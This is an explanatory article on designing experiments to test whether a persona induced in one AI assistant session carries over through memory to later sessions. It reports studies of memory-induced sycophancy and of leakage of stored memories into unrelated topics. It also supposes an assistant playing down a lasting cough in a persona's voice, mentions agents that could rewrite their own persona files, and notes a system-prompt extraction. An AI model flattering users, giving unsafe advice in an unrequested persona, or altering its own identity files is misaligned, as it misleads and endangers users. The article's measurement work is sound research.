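# Measuring whether a persona induced in one session carries over to later ones in AI assistants with memory

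## What persona carryover is and how memory could cause it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. A user can prompt an assistant to adopt a character with a name, a manner of speaking and opinions that the assistant does not otherwise express. The character used to end with the conversation. Since 2024 the companies behind these assistants have added memory, features that take information from one conversation and supply it to later ones, and the character may carry over with that information. Persona carryover occurs when a character from an earlier conversation changes how the assistant acts in a later one, in which nobody asked for it.

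A session is one conversation with its own context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes an answer. A persona is the character an assistant speaks as, made up of its name, tone, claims about itself and typical attitudes. A stance is a position on one question, and a user can induce one without changing the persona. For example, a user might argue for an hour that doctors prescribe too many antibiotics until the assistant agrees, still under its own name and in its usual tone. If the assistant agrees again in a session the next week, only the stance has carried over.

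Suppose a user spends a long evening persuading an assistant that its name is Wren. As Wren, the assistant claims to have feelings and calls doctors overcautious. Two days later the same user opens a new session and asks whether a cough that has lasted three weeks needs a doctor. The evening is the induction session, in which the user brings about the persona, and the later session is the probe session, in which a researcher would look for it. Playing down the cough in Wren's voice would be a harmful failure of personalisation, since the user never asked Wren for medical advice in that session.

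Some users report persona carryover. In *ChatGPT Persona. Non-standard interactions*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes creating a rich socialite called Amber Summers while writing characters with an older model. Months later, the user says, her mannerisms appeared in every new chat with a newer model. The post is a reason to test for carryover but not a substitute for a test, because the user supplies no transcripts or comparison. Another participant suggested two ordinary explanations, either a saved memory that told the assistant to act like Amber or a description of her that the user had typed into the custom instructions and forgotten.

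### Why the model alone cannot bring a persona back

Developers fix a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, during training, and talking to the model does not change them. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) calls conventional models stateless generators for this reason. Even inside one session the model starts afresh at every turn. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the interface it offers developers as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation history with each request. The assistant can refer to the third message while answering the tenth only because the third message is part of the input again. (There is one slow exception. OpenAI may train later models on personal users' chats if their settings allow it, but that would alter a future model for everybody and is an unlikely way for one user's Wren to return two days later.)

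Within a session, the resent conversation history can keep a persona going. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment on part of this mechanism, using a persona called Aura. The experimenters altered the internal activations cached for the assistant's earlier turns and left the rest of the context unchanged. The persona of the current answer shifted, which suggests that the model rebuilds its character partly by attending to what it computed during those turns. The experiment concerns persona maintenance within one session. A new session contains no earlier assistant turns, so this mechanism cannot operate across sessions unless a memory system brings back some turns from earlier ones.

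Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, draw the line in a useful place: context is the information currently exposed to the model, and memory is the mechanism that determines what information survives and when it can re-enter the context. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the cycle as a pair of equations. Without the terms for goals and feedback they read

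$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\, R(M_t, x_t)\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the user's message, $M_t$ the stored memory, $R$ the operation that reads from it, $\pi_\theta$ the model, $a_t$ the answer and $U$ the operation that updates the store. The answer $a_t$ appears in the update, so Wren's own words can end up in memory. And once the induction session has closed, it can influence a later answer only through $R(M_t, x_t)$, if the user's messages and settings are the same as they would otherwise have been.

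### Four memory designs

In the simplest design, $R$ ignores the message and returns everything. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, the text an operator places ahead of the user's first message. The prompt included a tool named "bio" that let the model write notes that would appear in the context of later conversations. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark for failures that memory causes, write this list design as $p = [\mathcal{M}_u \,\|\, q]$, where the prompt $p$ is the user's whole set of stored statements $\mathcal{M}_u$ joined to the new query $q$. They consider it the most common design in current assistants, based largely on system prompts that outsiders have extracted.

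A second design keeps a larger store, often of past conversations, and searches it. Typically the system converts each stored passage and the search query into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar search of past chats. The user asks what an earlier conversation covered, and the search appears in the new chat as a tool call.

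Other systems maintain a summary and keep rewriting it. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, explains that the older saved memories needed strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, whereas the new background process goes through many conversations and picks up context that users never asked it to remember. That difference could matter a good deal for Wren, since few users who play with a persona also say "remember this". Anthropic has gone roughly the other way. Its legacy system rewrote a synthesis of the user's chats every 24 hours. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude has saved short topic files during the conversation.

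The fourth design, identity files, is used in agents, which are programs in which a model acts over long periods with tools and files. OpenClaw, a framework for running personal agents, keeps persona, boundaries and tone in SOUL.md, the agent's name and "vibe" in IDENTITY.md, and the user's profile in USER.md. It places the contents of these files in the system prompt on the first turn of a new session. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says that the model remembers only what is saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state". Identity files are the only design here with a place reserved for the assistant's own character. The others mostly hold notes about the user, so Wren would have to be stored as one of those notes.

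Products combine these designs. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps among the sources that can affect an answer, depending on plan and region.

### Five steps from one session to the next

To come back in the probe session, Wren has to get through expression, extraction, storage, injection and enactment.

Expression is the appearance of the persona in the induction session, and it may be partial. The assistant might accept the name but refuse to claim feelings, or write Wren's lines as fiction while continuing to speak as itself. A researcher who does not check expression could mistake a failed induction for a failure to carry over.

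A persona seems most likely to be lost altogether during extraction, the step in which a memory system turns the conversation into stored text. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) observes that memory in companion systems is often about what the user said, prefers, plans or needs, and that this is enough for personalisation but not for a persona with a continuing life. An extractor of that type might write "The user likes to call the assistant Wren" and drop the rest. It might also write "The user thinks doctors are overcautious", attributing to the user an opinion that Wren held in the induction session. An assistant that later plays down the cough because of that note is deferring to the user's supposed belief rather than acting from a persona.

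Product rules further limit what gets saved. By default, Anthropic does not let Claude store sensitive matters such as the user's health or beliefs. The rule is about the user's own details, so an opinion that the assistant voiced about doctors is a borderline case. In some designs, the model decides during the conversation what to save, so it may write its notes on the induction session while speaking as Wren. Du points out that one bad write can pollute a memory store for many steps afterwards.

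Stored text can change. OpenAI gives a harmless example, in which the system revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The same process could turn a present-tense note about Wren into a note about a game the user once played, which would probably weaken the persona. Du describes a less deliberate loss called summarisation drift, in which each round of compression discards details that occur rarely. An instruction given once on the first day of a busy week may survive the first summary and be gone by the third. If so, the persona is more likely to last when a user greets Wren daily than when a user spent one evening on it.

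Identity files drift differently, because people and programs edit them. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents another agent framework, warns that a persona file that is continually modified may come to describe something other than what its name suggests, and its developers admit they have no way to detect this. In the experiments for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers did not let any agent write to its own SOUL.md, to try to prevent such drift. That precaution makes sense only if an agent might otherwise save a change of character for its later sessions.

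Injection places the stored text in the context of the new session. If the memory is a list, the whole list is injected whatever the user asks. With retrieval, the note or passage has to match the query, and Du notes that the user's immediate message is often a poor query, since "Why did that crash?" does not resemble the crash log needed to answer it. A question about a cough may fetch an exchange in which Wren mocked doctors and miss the one in which the assistant took the name. Identity files have size limits (20,000 characters each by default in OpenClaw, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026)), and the framework truncates any text over the limit. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, part of the documentation for its Hermes agent, explains that memory enters the system prompt as a snapshot taken when the session starts, so a note saved halfway through a session is on disk while the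 prompt still holds the older version.

In the best-documented failure at this step, an agent lost a persona its owner had assigned. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated "Paul", an always-on agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 that had begun to treat Paul as somebody else. The surrounding software passed the persona text only with the command that opened a session, so every later turn ran without it. In a two-turn check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 while the conversation history stayed intact. Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in 40 sessions where one or more automated check-ins came before a human message, and 37 showed some failure, such as not recognising that a human was writing. None of the 20 sessions with the persona text present on every turn showed a failure.

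In a variation on that experiment, a persona-rich conversation with a human replaced the check-ins, and the agent continued as Paul in all 20 sessions even though the persona text was missing. The check-ins were both automated and poor in content, so it is unclear which property weakened the persona. But the result suggests that a memory system that returns excerpts of Wren talking may bring back more of Wren than one that returns a sentence about her.

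In the last step, enactment, the model speaks and acts as the persona with the stored text in its context. Injection does not always lead to enactment. Fraile Navarro asked agents that had gone back to chatting normally after the fault, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 in the control group, even though Paul appeared throughout the conversation history. This result comes from one model in one software setup.

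### Carryover as a difference between two conditions

Since so much can happen along the way, seeing something like Wren in a later session settles very little. Behavioural carryover is a change in how the assistant acts in a later session that an earlier session caused, and a causal claim needs a comparison. Let $Y$ be a score for how far the assistant acts as Wren in the probe session. Write $Y_1$ for the score when the induction session took place, and $Y_0$ for the score when an ordinary conversation took its place, with the same model, settings and probe messages. Carryover is then

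$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0].$$

The expectations account for variation between runs, which occurs because a model samples its answers. Attributing the difference to memory also requires a comparison with memory switched off.

This subtraction removes some of what looks like carryover. A model may talk about feelings or take a relaxed view of coughs by default, and a user who has met Wren will hear Wren in it, but the behaviour appears in both conditions and cancels. The subtraction also removes the effect of a user inducing the persona again without noticing. In the forum thread about Amber Summers, another user describes deleting every saved memory and custom instruction, opening a new chat with a companion called Artis, and feeling recognised. That user had planned to call Artis by name and then talked at length about continuity between them, which is plenty for a model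 to improvise on. A proper test uses identical probe messages in both conditions, so whatever they elicit by themselves raises $Y_0$ as much as $Y_1$. Custom instructions, which OpenAI treats as separate from memory, should also be the same in both conditions, because a description of Wren that the user typed there would reach the new session even if the induction session had never happened.

Comparing the two conditions does not remove the effect of recall. An assistant that says "Last time you called me Wren" could know this only from the earlier session, so the conditions differ, even though it may speak in its ordinary voice and still recommend a doctor. Only the choice of $Y$ can exclude recall, by scoring whether the assistant acts as Wren and not whether it knows about her.

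Most published studies related to this question don't measure persona carryover directly. Pulipaka and colleagues measured memory-induced sycophancy, which is unwarranted agreement with a user caused by stored information about that user, and the leakage of irrelevant memories into unrelated topics. Across 18 models, the median failure rates were 97% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage. Those rates are for samples that a search procedure selected for provoking failures. A language model invented the memories and human reviewers checked them, so no session induced a persona and no memory system extracted memories from a conversation. Other work follows persona drift within one long session, where the whole history is still in the context, or, as with Paul, the loss of a deliberately assigned persona. Each covers only part of what would have to happen for Wren to carry over. Testing the whole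 process requires a session in which a user talks an assistant into a persona, a working memory system, and a fresh session with a control condition for comparison.

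## Arranging the sessions

Nobody appears to have published the complete test, in which researchers talk an assistant into a persona in one session and look for it in a new one, with memory switched on and off. There seems to be no such study on arXiv, where many papers in this field first appear, though one may exist elsewhere, perhaps inside a company. For now, anyone planning the test has to assemble it from studies that each ran part of it, usually for another purpose.

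The closest relative concerns working habits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents chains of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks, one task to a session, and changed the underlying model partway along the chain. The new model received the history that its predecessor had left. In one shopping example, a small model working from its own history typed short product queries and bought the wrong item. Working from a larger model's history, which recorded the same earlier purchases, it typed more detailed queries and bought the right one. The researchers expressed such shifts as a fraction,

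$$\pi_{X \to Y} = \frac{v_{X\to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y},$$

where $v_Y$ is the average of some feature of the recipient model's behaviour, such as query length, when it works from its own history, $v_X$ is the same average for the source model, and $v_{X\to Y}$ is the recipient's average after it inherits the source's history. Zero means that the recipient kept its own habits, and one means that it matched the source. The transfer ran in both directions. When the larger model inherited the smaller one's shopping history, it mentioned budgets and verification almost as rarely as the smaller one did.

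Replacing the transcripts with summaries reduced the transfer in all three kinds of task, which suggests Wren is less likely to carry over in most memory designs, since they store notes rather than transcripts. But these models had not been persuaded to adopt their habits, which involved searching and checking rather than character. The main condition also carried over the full history, with no memory system choosing what to keep. A tester could still borrow the model swap, using a compliant model to play Wren in the induction session and probing a stricter one afterwards. This would show whether a model that refuses to become Wren when asked will do so when the persona arrives through memory.

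### Who does the persuading

A script is the simplest way to supply the user's side of the induction session. The same messages go out in the same order every time, so any difference between runs comes from the assistant. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to cast chatbots as psychotherapy clients. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini produced life stories that presented their training as a hard childhood, but Claude repeatedly declined the role. A script can't adapt to a refusal, and a line such as "I'm so glad you told me your name, Wren" makes little sense after the assistant has said that it has no such name.

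A script can go further and supply both sides of the conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which measured how far assistants echo users' stored beliefs, fed synthetic chat histories into three memory systems that developers can add to a model (Mem0, MemOS and Zep). This method guarantees that the Wren persona appears in the transcript, but it can't show whether the assistant would have adopted that persona in a real conversation. It also can't test a product in which the model itself writes notes during the conversation.

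A simulated user is a second language model instructed to induce the persona, and it can respond when the assistant resists. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used one to plant personal details through ordinary multi-turn dialogue and left storage and retrieval to the memory framework. The study measured whether the stored details led an agent to choose worse settings when using its tools, not whether they changed its persona or stance, but the planting method would transfer directly to persona studies.

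The model that simulates the user can affect the result. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy within one conversation, ran the same scenarios on three assistants with three different simulators. Each assistant's sycophancy rate barely moved (38% to 42% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). On the benchmark's other scale, failures rose steeply with the strength of the simulator, apparently in part because a stronger one would restate vulnerable feelings turn after turn until a detached reply clearly counted as a failure. Inducing a persona with feelings depends on that kind of pressure, so testers would do well to try at least two simulators before attributing a result to the assistant.

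Human users are the most realistic and the hardest to hold constant, because they also change between sessions. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people through repeated sessions with an agent. The more a person felt in one session that the agent remembered them, the deeper they rated the relationship in the next, though the association was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.165). Someone who believes that Wren remembers them may confide more the next time and so draw out the warmth that the test is meant to detect. A sensible compromise is to have people conduct the induction sessions and use fixed text for the probe.

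### Checking that the persona took hold

Before closing the induction session, the researcher needs to check whether the Wren persona appeared. They can score the existing transcript, or ask the assistant its name in a fork, a copy of the conversation that they discard afterwards. Asking in the original conversation is riskier because the memory system will process the question and answer, and could easily store a sentence such as "The assistant confirmed that its name is Wren". The researcher should score the name, the claimed feelings, the tone and the view of doctors separately, since the assistant may express only part of the persona.

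Some inductions will fail, and it is tempting to drop them. Doing so spoils the comparison with the control condition whenever the runs cover several models, scripts or simulated users. The successful inductions will come mostly from the compliant models, while the control group contains all of them, and a compliant model may score higher on a Wren scale whether or not it ever met Wren. The cleaner course is to keep every run and report the share $q$ in which the persona took hold. If a failed induction has no effect on later sessions, then

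$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = q\,\Delta_{\text{took}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is the carryover across all runs and $\Delta_{\text{took}}$ the carryover among the successful ones. To take an invented case, suppose that 40 of 100 inductions succeed and that the probe scores of all 100 runs average 6 points above the control. The carryover among the 40 would be 6 / 0.4 = 15 points. The assumption deserves a look at the stored text, though. A memory system may well save "The user wants the assistant to be called Wren" from a session in which the assistant refused.

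### Closing the session and waiting

Software often distinguishes between starting a new session and resuming an old one. Fraile Navarro found that the agent Paul lost its persona because of this distinction. A tester who resumes a session by accident may leave the old transcript in the context and mistake an ordinary continuation for carryover through memory. Where a log of what the model received is available, the tester can use it to tell the two apart.

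The memory system then needs time to save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as extracting memories at each turn and Claude as doing so at the end of a session, though both products have changed since. If a probe is sent too early, the store is empty and the result looks the same as a persona that failed to carry over. *Recalling Too Well* avoids this by submitting the conversation, polling the system until it reports that extraction has finished, and only then retrieving what it stored. In a product without such a signal, the researcher can plant a harmless marker in the induction session, such as a pet's name, and wait until it appears among the saved memories. The marker only shows that something has been saved, and a slower process may still be working on the rest.

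*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether an assistant remembers facts about a user and ways of doing tasks for them. The memory updates after each session, before the next request arrives. In one setting, memory operations happen at fixed points, and in another, the assistant decides when to use its memory. For Wren, the fixed setting would be easier to repeat, but the other is closer to products in which the model chooses its own notes.

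An assistant may finish writing to its memory store without saving any of the persona. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a review of companion and assistant systems, describes one called GAIA that relies only on what the user has said, so that the assistant's wrong guesses don't enter the record as facts about the user. Under that rule, Wren's opinion of doctors would never reach the store unless the user repeated it. Other systems in the review keep a revisable memory about the agent itself, where Wren would fit. A researcher who can read the store should therefore copy it before the induction session and again after the write, without editing it. If the researcher corrected a garbled note about Wren, the study would no longer be testing what the memory system saved.

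### Filling the gap

The simplest test runs the probe session as soon as the memory write has finished. Carryover is most likely then, so if none appears, a longer interval is unlikely to produce it. But the invented user came back two days later, and real users do other things between sessions, which this test doesn't reproduce.

Memora, the benchmark that Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) present in *From Recall to Forgetting*, shows how to fill the interval. It tests whether assistants use current facts about a user and drop outdated ones, so its "personas" are profiles of users, not of the assistant's character. A simulator decides in which session each fact about a user appears, changes or becomes invalid, and it records the full memory state before and after every session. Between the sessions that change the memory, it places memory-neutral sessions, such as casual conversation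 or a request for clarification, that leave it unchanged. The weekly version averages 155 sessions and 103 memory operations per simulated user, so at least a third of the sessions are memory-neutral. Sessions that introduce a fact have an opening and some exploratory talk before the fact comes up.

Language models write the dialogues, and they tend to add plausible details that nobody planned. Three other models check that each conversation expresses the intended fact and introduces nothing else, and the conversation goes back for rewriting unless all three agree. People also read 5% of the conversations for each user profile and reject the whole batch if they find a mismatch. A gap for Wren needs a similar check that the filler sessions don't mention doctors or feelings or raise the question of what the assistant is called. A real extractor can still save something from a session that is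 "memory-neutral" in the simulator's records, such as a chat about spreadsheets.

Memora's simulated users have about 22 sessions a day, more than almost any real user, which matters if sessions and days have different effects. A store that summarises its contents will lose detail as sessions accumulate. *A Life of Its Own* describes a memory component, Ombre Brain, in which memories fade gradually, and that fading might depend more on elapsed time. Testers can vary the number of sessions and the number of days separately, much as Fraile Navarro put 1, 3, 7 or 15 automated check-ins before the same human message.

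The links between memories may degrade over the gap while the memories themselves remain. Qin and colleagues ran each simulated user through 25 sessions without correcting the store. The share of failures that came from lost or confused relations between stored items rose from 59.8% in early sessions to 72.9% in late ones. In Wren's case, a store might keep the name and the view that doctors are overcautious but lose the fact that Wren held that view.

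The gap sessions can also be either written in advance or run live. If the assistant takes part live with its memory on, it may greet the user as Wren in the first gap session, and the memory system will then store that greeting. Repeated over later sessions, this can reinforce the persona several times before the probe. The reinforcement is still a consequence of the induction session, and it happens to real users, so live sessions measure the total effect. Feeding the memory system prewritten sessions prevents the reinforcement and measures what survives from the induction session alone. The two results could differ a lot, so a report of either should state how the gap sessions were run.

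The company may also update the model while the experimenter waits between sessions. Khadangi and colleagues collected data from public products, and they balanced their conditions across blocks of collection so that an update would not affect one condition more than another. If the gap is days or weeks, the induced and control runs need to start and finish at the same time.

### The probe session

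The probe works best as text written beforehand and sent unchanged in every condition. A simulated user is a poor choice at this stage because it also reacts to the assistant's memory. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), a study of simulated conversations between users and assistants, users played by GPT-6.1 Sol questioned how the assistant knew something in 9.4% of their messages when the assistant had memory. Without memory, the rate for the various simulated users was between 0.9% and 1.4%. Such questions make the user's behaviour differ between conditions as well as the assistant's, so the researcher can't tell which of them produced the persona.

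The probe must not supply the persona either. Qin and colleagues leave previously established details out of later requests so that only memory can provide them, and the probe must likewise leave out Wren's name, her manner and any hint of a shared past. Khadangi and colleagues' main experiment shows how much a prompt can bring back by itself. It ran 200 sessions on the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini with memory and personalisation switched off, 25 in each of eight conditions. The conditions combined two types of interview (psychotherapy or non-clinical autobiographical), two interviewer manners (warm or neutral) and two formats (one continuous conversation or a new chat for each question). The questions were the same throughout ("If you had a recurring fear, what would it be?"). Coders who did not know the condition marked each answer for themes such as punishment, evaluation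 and fear of replacement, and the total for a session was its score.

The researchers report whole-session retention of 96.4%, calculated as the average score with resets divided by the average score with continuous conversation. The conditions differed by 0.13 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). Retention on the last question, which followed two unrelated tasks, was 75.2%. Neither figure shows persistence across sessions. Nothing persisted, because every new chat began with the same setup text that had cast the model as a client or an interviewee. The experiment measured how reliably the setup and the question elicit the story again in a new chat. If a tester opened the probe session with the induction prompt and found 96% of the original themes, almost none of that result should be credited to memory.

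The two conditions are identical until the first answer has been given, so it was almost guaranteed that first answers would contain the same number of themes on average (2.33), though the report treats this as meaningful. The last question asked the model to return to "the earlier conversation" and say which themes kept repeating. In a fresh chat there was no earlier conversation, but the models still produced three quarters as many themes as they did with a real history, so a probe that refers to a shared past can lead a model to invent one.

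Tone has a similar effect. In a separate experiment with the same products, the model averaged 13.1 on a 21-point anxiety questionnaire after an interview with a warm therapist, and 0.04 after a neutral interviewer asked the same questions. An affectionate probe could therefore produce a Wren with feelings on any account, new or old.

Over the first ten interview questions, the number of themes per answer rose when the conversation continued and fell when each question had its own chat. On the last question, ChatGPT and Grok each produced about one standard deviation more themes with the history present, while Gemini hardly differed. In a probe session with several questions, then, only the first answer is free of the session's own influence. In later answers the assistant is also responding to what it has just said, so a trace of Wren in the first answer could become a full portrayal by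 the fifth. Researchers can put one question in each probe session or score the first answer separately.

Experimenters also have to choose which topic to ask about. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) studied whether refusals, sycophancy and hallucination (confident false statements) persist from turn to turn within one conversation. It treated each conversation as a chain with two states, behaviour present or absent, and added the probability of staying present to the probability of staying absent. The sum would be 1 if the previous turn made no difference. It averaged 1.31 over six datasets and three open models, and was highest for refusal, at nearly 1.6, and lowest for hallucination, at about 1.1. On one of the refusal datasets, a model refused 90% of the time after a refusal, compared with 33% after any other answer.

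In those conversations the researchers had sorted the questions so that similar ones were next to each other. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions so that the topic jumped from turn to turn. Sorting may have produced part of the effect, because a model tends to treat two similar questions the same way even when it cannot see its earlier answers. The study tested single behaviours within one session and did not examine personas. But both explanations, influence from earlier answers and similarity between questions, predict that a question close to the topic of the induction will bring out more of the old behaviour than a distant one.

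A test for Wren therefore needs probes both on and off the topic of medicine. Asking only about coughs would overstate how far the persona spreads, and asking only for recipes could miss a persona that surfaces whenever medicine comes up. A positive on-topic result is also ambiguous. An assistant that plays down a cough may be acting as Wren, may have kept her stance on doctors, or may be deferring to a stored note about what the user thinks. A stored opinion about doctors can't explain why an assistant would sign a pancake recipe as Wren and add that it missed the user. Off-topic effects do occur while the earlier conversation is still in the context. Khadangi and colleagues inserted tasks such as summarising *Cinderella*, and the interview's themes leaked into such answers in 0% to 61% of sessions, depending on the model and the experiment.

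### Keeping the probes out of memory

The memory system may process a probe session like any other conversation. After the question about the cough, the store may contain a note that the user has had a cough for three weeks and that the assistant advised waiting. The next probe then runs with a memory that the induction session did not create. If Wren appeared in the first probe, the store now holds a second record of her, and if the ordinary assistant answered instead, the store holds evidence against her. Either way, the order of the probes starts to affect the results.

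*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of probing a conversation without disturbing it. The researchers had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an early open chatbot, talk to each other for eight rounds, each with a persona assigned in its system prompt. Afterwards they went back to each round, replaced the simulated user's message with a probe question and had the assistant answer again. To test an instruction to always reply in French, for example, they asked what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program estimated how likely it was that the answer was in French. They replaced the message only in a copy, so the probe didn't affect the original dialogue. Over 200 conversations, the assistant followed its persona less and less and gradually picked up the simulated user's. The study measured the loss of an assigned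 persona within one conversation, on a model that has since been superseded, so its method is more useful today than its numbers. The assistant's drift towards the simulated user's persona still matters for studies that use a simulated user to induce a persona, because some of what appears in the assistant may be the simulator's own manner.

Within one conversation, a fork only has to copy text, and *ContextEcho* (2026) takes the same precaution with long coding sessions. Across sessions, a fork also has to copy the memory store and, for agents, the state of the applications they use. Qin and colleagues track both from one session to the next. If a fork copied only the memory, a note that Wren left in a calendar would still be there. Where copying is impossible, each probe can instead start with a fresh store and a full rerun of the induction session. *Recalling Too Well* gives every test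 item its own isolated store.

With 30 induction sessions and ten probes for each, a researcher who can fork the store runs 30 inductions and 300 short probe sessions. Without forking, the same design needs 300 inductions. But the ten forks of one store share a single induction and extraction, so if the extractor dropped Wren's name, it is missing from all ten. The number of independent observations is therefore closer to 30 than 300, and the analysis should average within each induction before comparing across inductions. Choi and colleagues similarly averaged within each chain of tasks, then across chains.

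Some researchers will want the probes to accumulate, because a real user's sessions do. *MicroVerse* (2026), in which simulated agents with long-term memory can rewrite their own identity profiles, records those profiles at fixed intervals, whether or not they have just changed, so the record does not favour moments of change. The same schedule would suit a long series with Wren, with researchers forking the memory store at set points for the formal probes while the main series continues. On a commercial product, nobody outside the company can copy the store, so each probe needs a separate account with its own induction session.

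## Choosing the baselines

Carryover is a difference between two conditions, and the choice of the second one determines what that difference measures. There are six main candidates.

| Baseline | What the probe session receives | Where a difference from the Wren condition could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | No stored text and no memory feature | Anything memory brings: its instructions, its length, its content |
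| No earlier session | The memory feature with an empty store | Any stored text, whatever it is about |
| Neutral earlier session, memory on | Notes from an ordinary conversation | What happened in the induction session |
| Another user's memory | Notes from a stranger's sessions | Text about this user's history, as opposed to somebody's |
| Matched filler | Irrelevant text of the same length and structure | The content of the stored text, as opposed to its length |
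| Whole earlier transcript | The induction session in full | What the memory system dropped or changed |

Turning memory off is the obvious baseline but the least specific, because switching memory on changes several things at once. In the simulated conversations of *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, the assistant with memory received facts about the user and an instruction to draw on them naturally, as if it already knew the person. The assistant without memory was told to stay within the conversation and not to claim to remember earlier sessions. The first instruction may make an assistant sound warmer to any user, and a researcher looking for Wren's warmth will count that as carryover. Turning memory on with an empty store keeps the product's instructions, so it shows what effect they have without stored text.

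The neutral session needs to cover the same topic as the induction session. If the control user works on spreadsheets instead, the two memory stores differ in topic as well as in persona, and an assistant with notes about medicine may answer a question about a cough differently without adopting any persona. Discussing doctors with the ordinary assistant is a closer control. In an additional group, the user could call doctors overcautious while the assistant keeps its own name and view. Comparing the Wren group with this one separates the return of the persona from deference to the user's opinion.

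### Four cells and one estimate

The most useful arrangement crosses two of these comparisons. The first session is either induced or neutral, and memory in the probe session is either on or off. Writing $p$ for the rate at which the assistant acts as Wren, the effect of the induction that travels through memory is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{mem}} = (p_{\text{induced, on}} - p_{\text{induced, off}}) - (p_{\text{neutral, on}} - p_{\text{neutral, off}}).$$

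Here are some invented rates for Wren:

| First session | Memory on | Memory off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Neutral | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

The 10% in the memory-off column is the model's ordinary rate. Memory raises the rate by 5 points even after a neutral conversation, perhaps because the assistant becomes more familiar with anyone it has notes on. A researcher who ran only the top row would therefore attribute 30 points to the induction instead of 25.

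Memory should stay on during both kinds of first session and be turned off only for the probe. A model that can write notes may behave differently while it is being talked into a persona, so if memory were off from the start, the memory-on and memory-off conditions could differ before the probe began. A researcher who can fork the memory store can run one induction and then send the same probe twice, once with the stored text injected and once without it.

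The memory-on column alone also gives 25 points (40 minus 15), which is the carryover $\Delta$ defined earlier, and the estimate is more precise. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the 95% margin is about ±12 points for the two-cell difference and about ±15 for the four-cell estimate, because each extra cell adds sampling error. The memory-off cells are still useful as a check on the experiment.

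With memory off, the probe session should receive the same input whichever session came before it, so the induced and neutral histories should produce the same rate. If the rates differ, the cause may be chance or something other than memory that connects the sessions, such as custom instructions the user edited during the induction, a session that resumed instead of starting afresh, or a note Wren left in a calendar. With 100 runs per cell and a true rate of 10%, chance alone will often produce a gap of several points, and only a gap of more than about 8 points stands out from chance. Narrowing that margin to 3 points takes roughly 800 runs per cell, so a small experiment that passes this check rules out only large leaks.

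Suppose the induced, memory-off cell in the invented example had been 18% instead. The four-cell estimate would fall to (40 − 18) − (15 − 10) = 17 points, while the memory-on column would still give 25. The 25 points measure the induction's total effect on the later session, and the 17 measure the part that memory added. If the switch disables only part of the memory system, the other 8 points also come from memory, and 17 is too low. People outside the company often can't see what a product's switch disables, so they should report both figures.

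### Sycophancy with two weeks of real context

The closest published study with real users, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), compared several kinds of context and measured sycophancy. The researchers asked 38 US college students to use a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. Over two weeks, the students averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of conversation each. Each student had a single continuous chat, so the study has no session boundary, and the researchers did not induce a persona.

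The researchers then gave these conversations to other models as context and asked new questions. They mainly measured agreement sycophancy, which is advice that flatters the user's self-image by being too agreeable. They took ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and rewrote them so that any student might have sent them. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

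Each of five models answered with no context and with three kinds of context. The first was synthetic, made by joining random conversations from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT-written exchanges about facts and writing tasks, until they matched the length of a student's history. The second was the student's own conversation. The third was a memory profile of at most 20 sentences that a model had written from that conversation, along with a prompt to consider the user's personality when responding.

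The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points with each type of context. Asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model | No context | Synthetic chats | Student's own chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6* | +2.1* | +32.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9* | +2.8* |
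| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3* |

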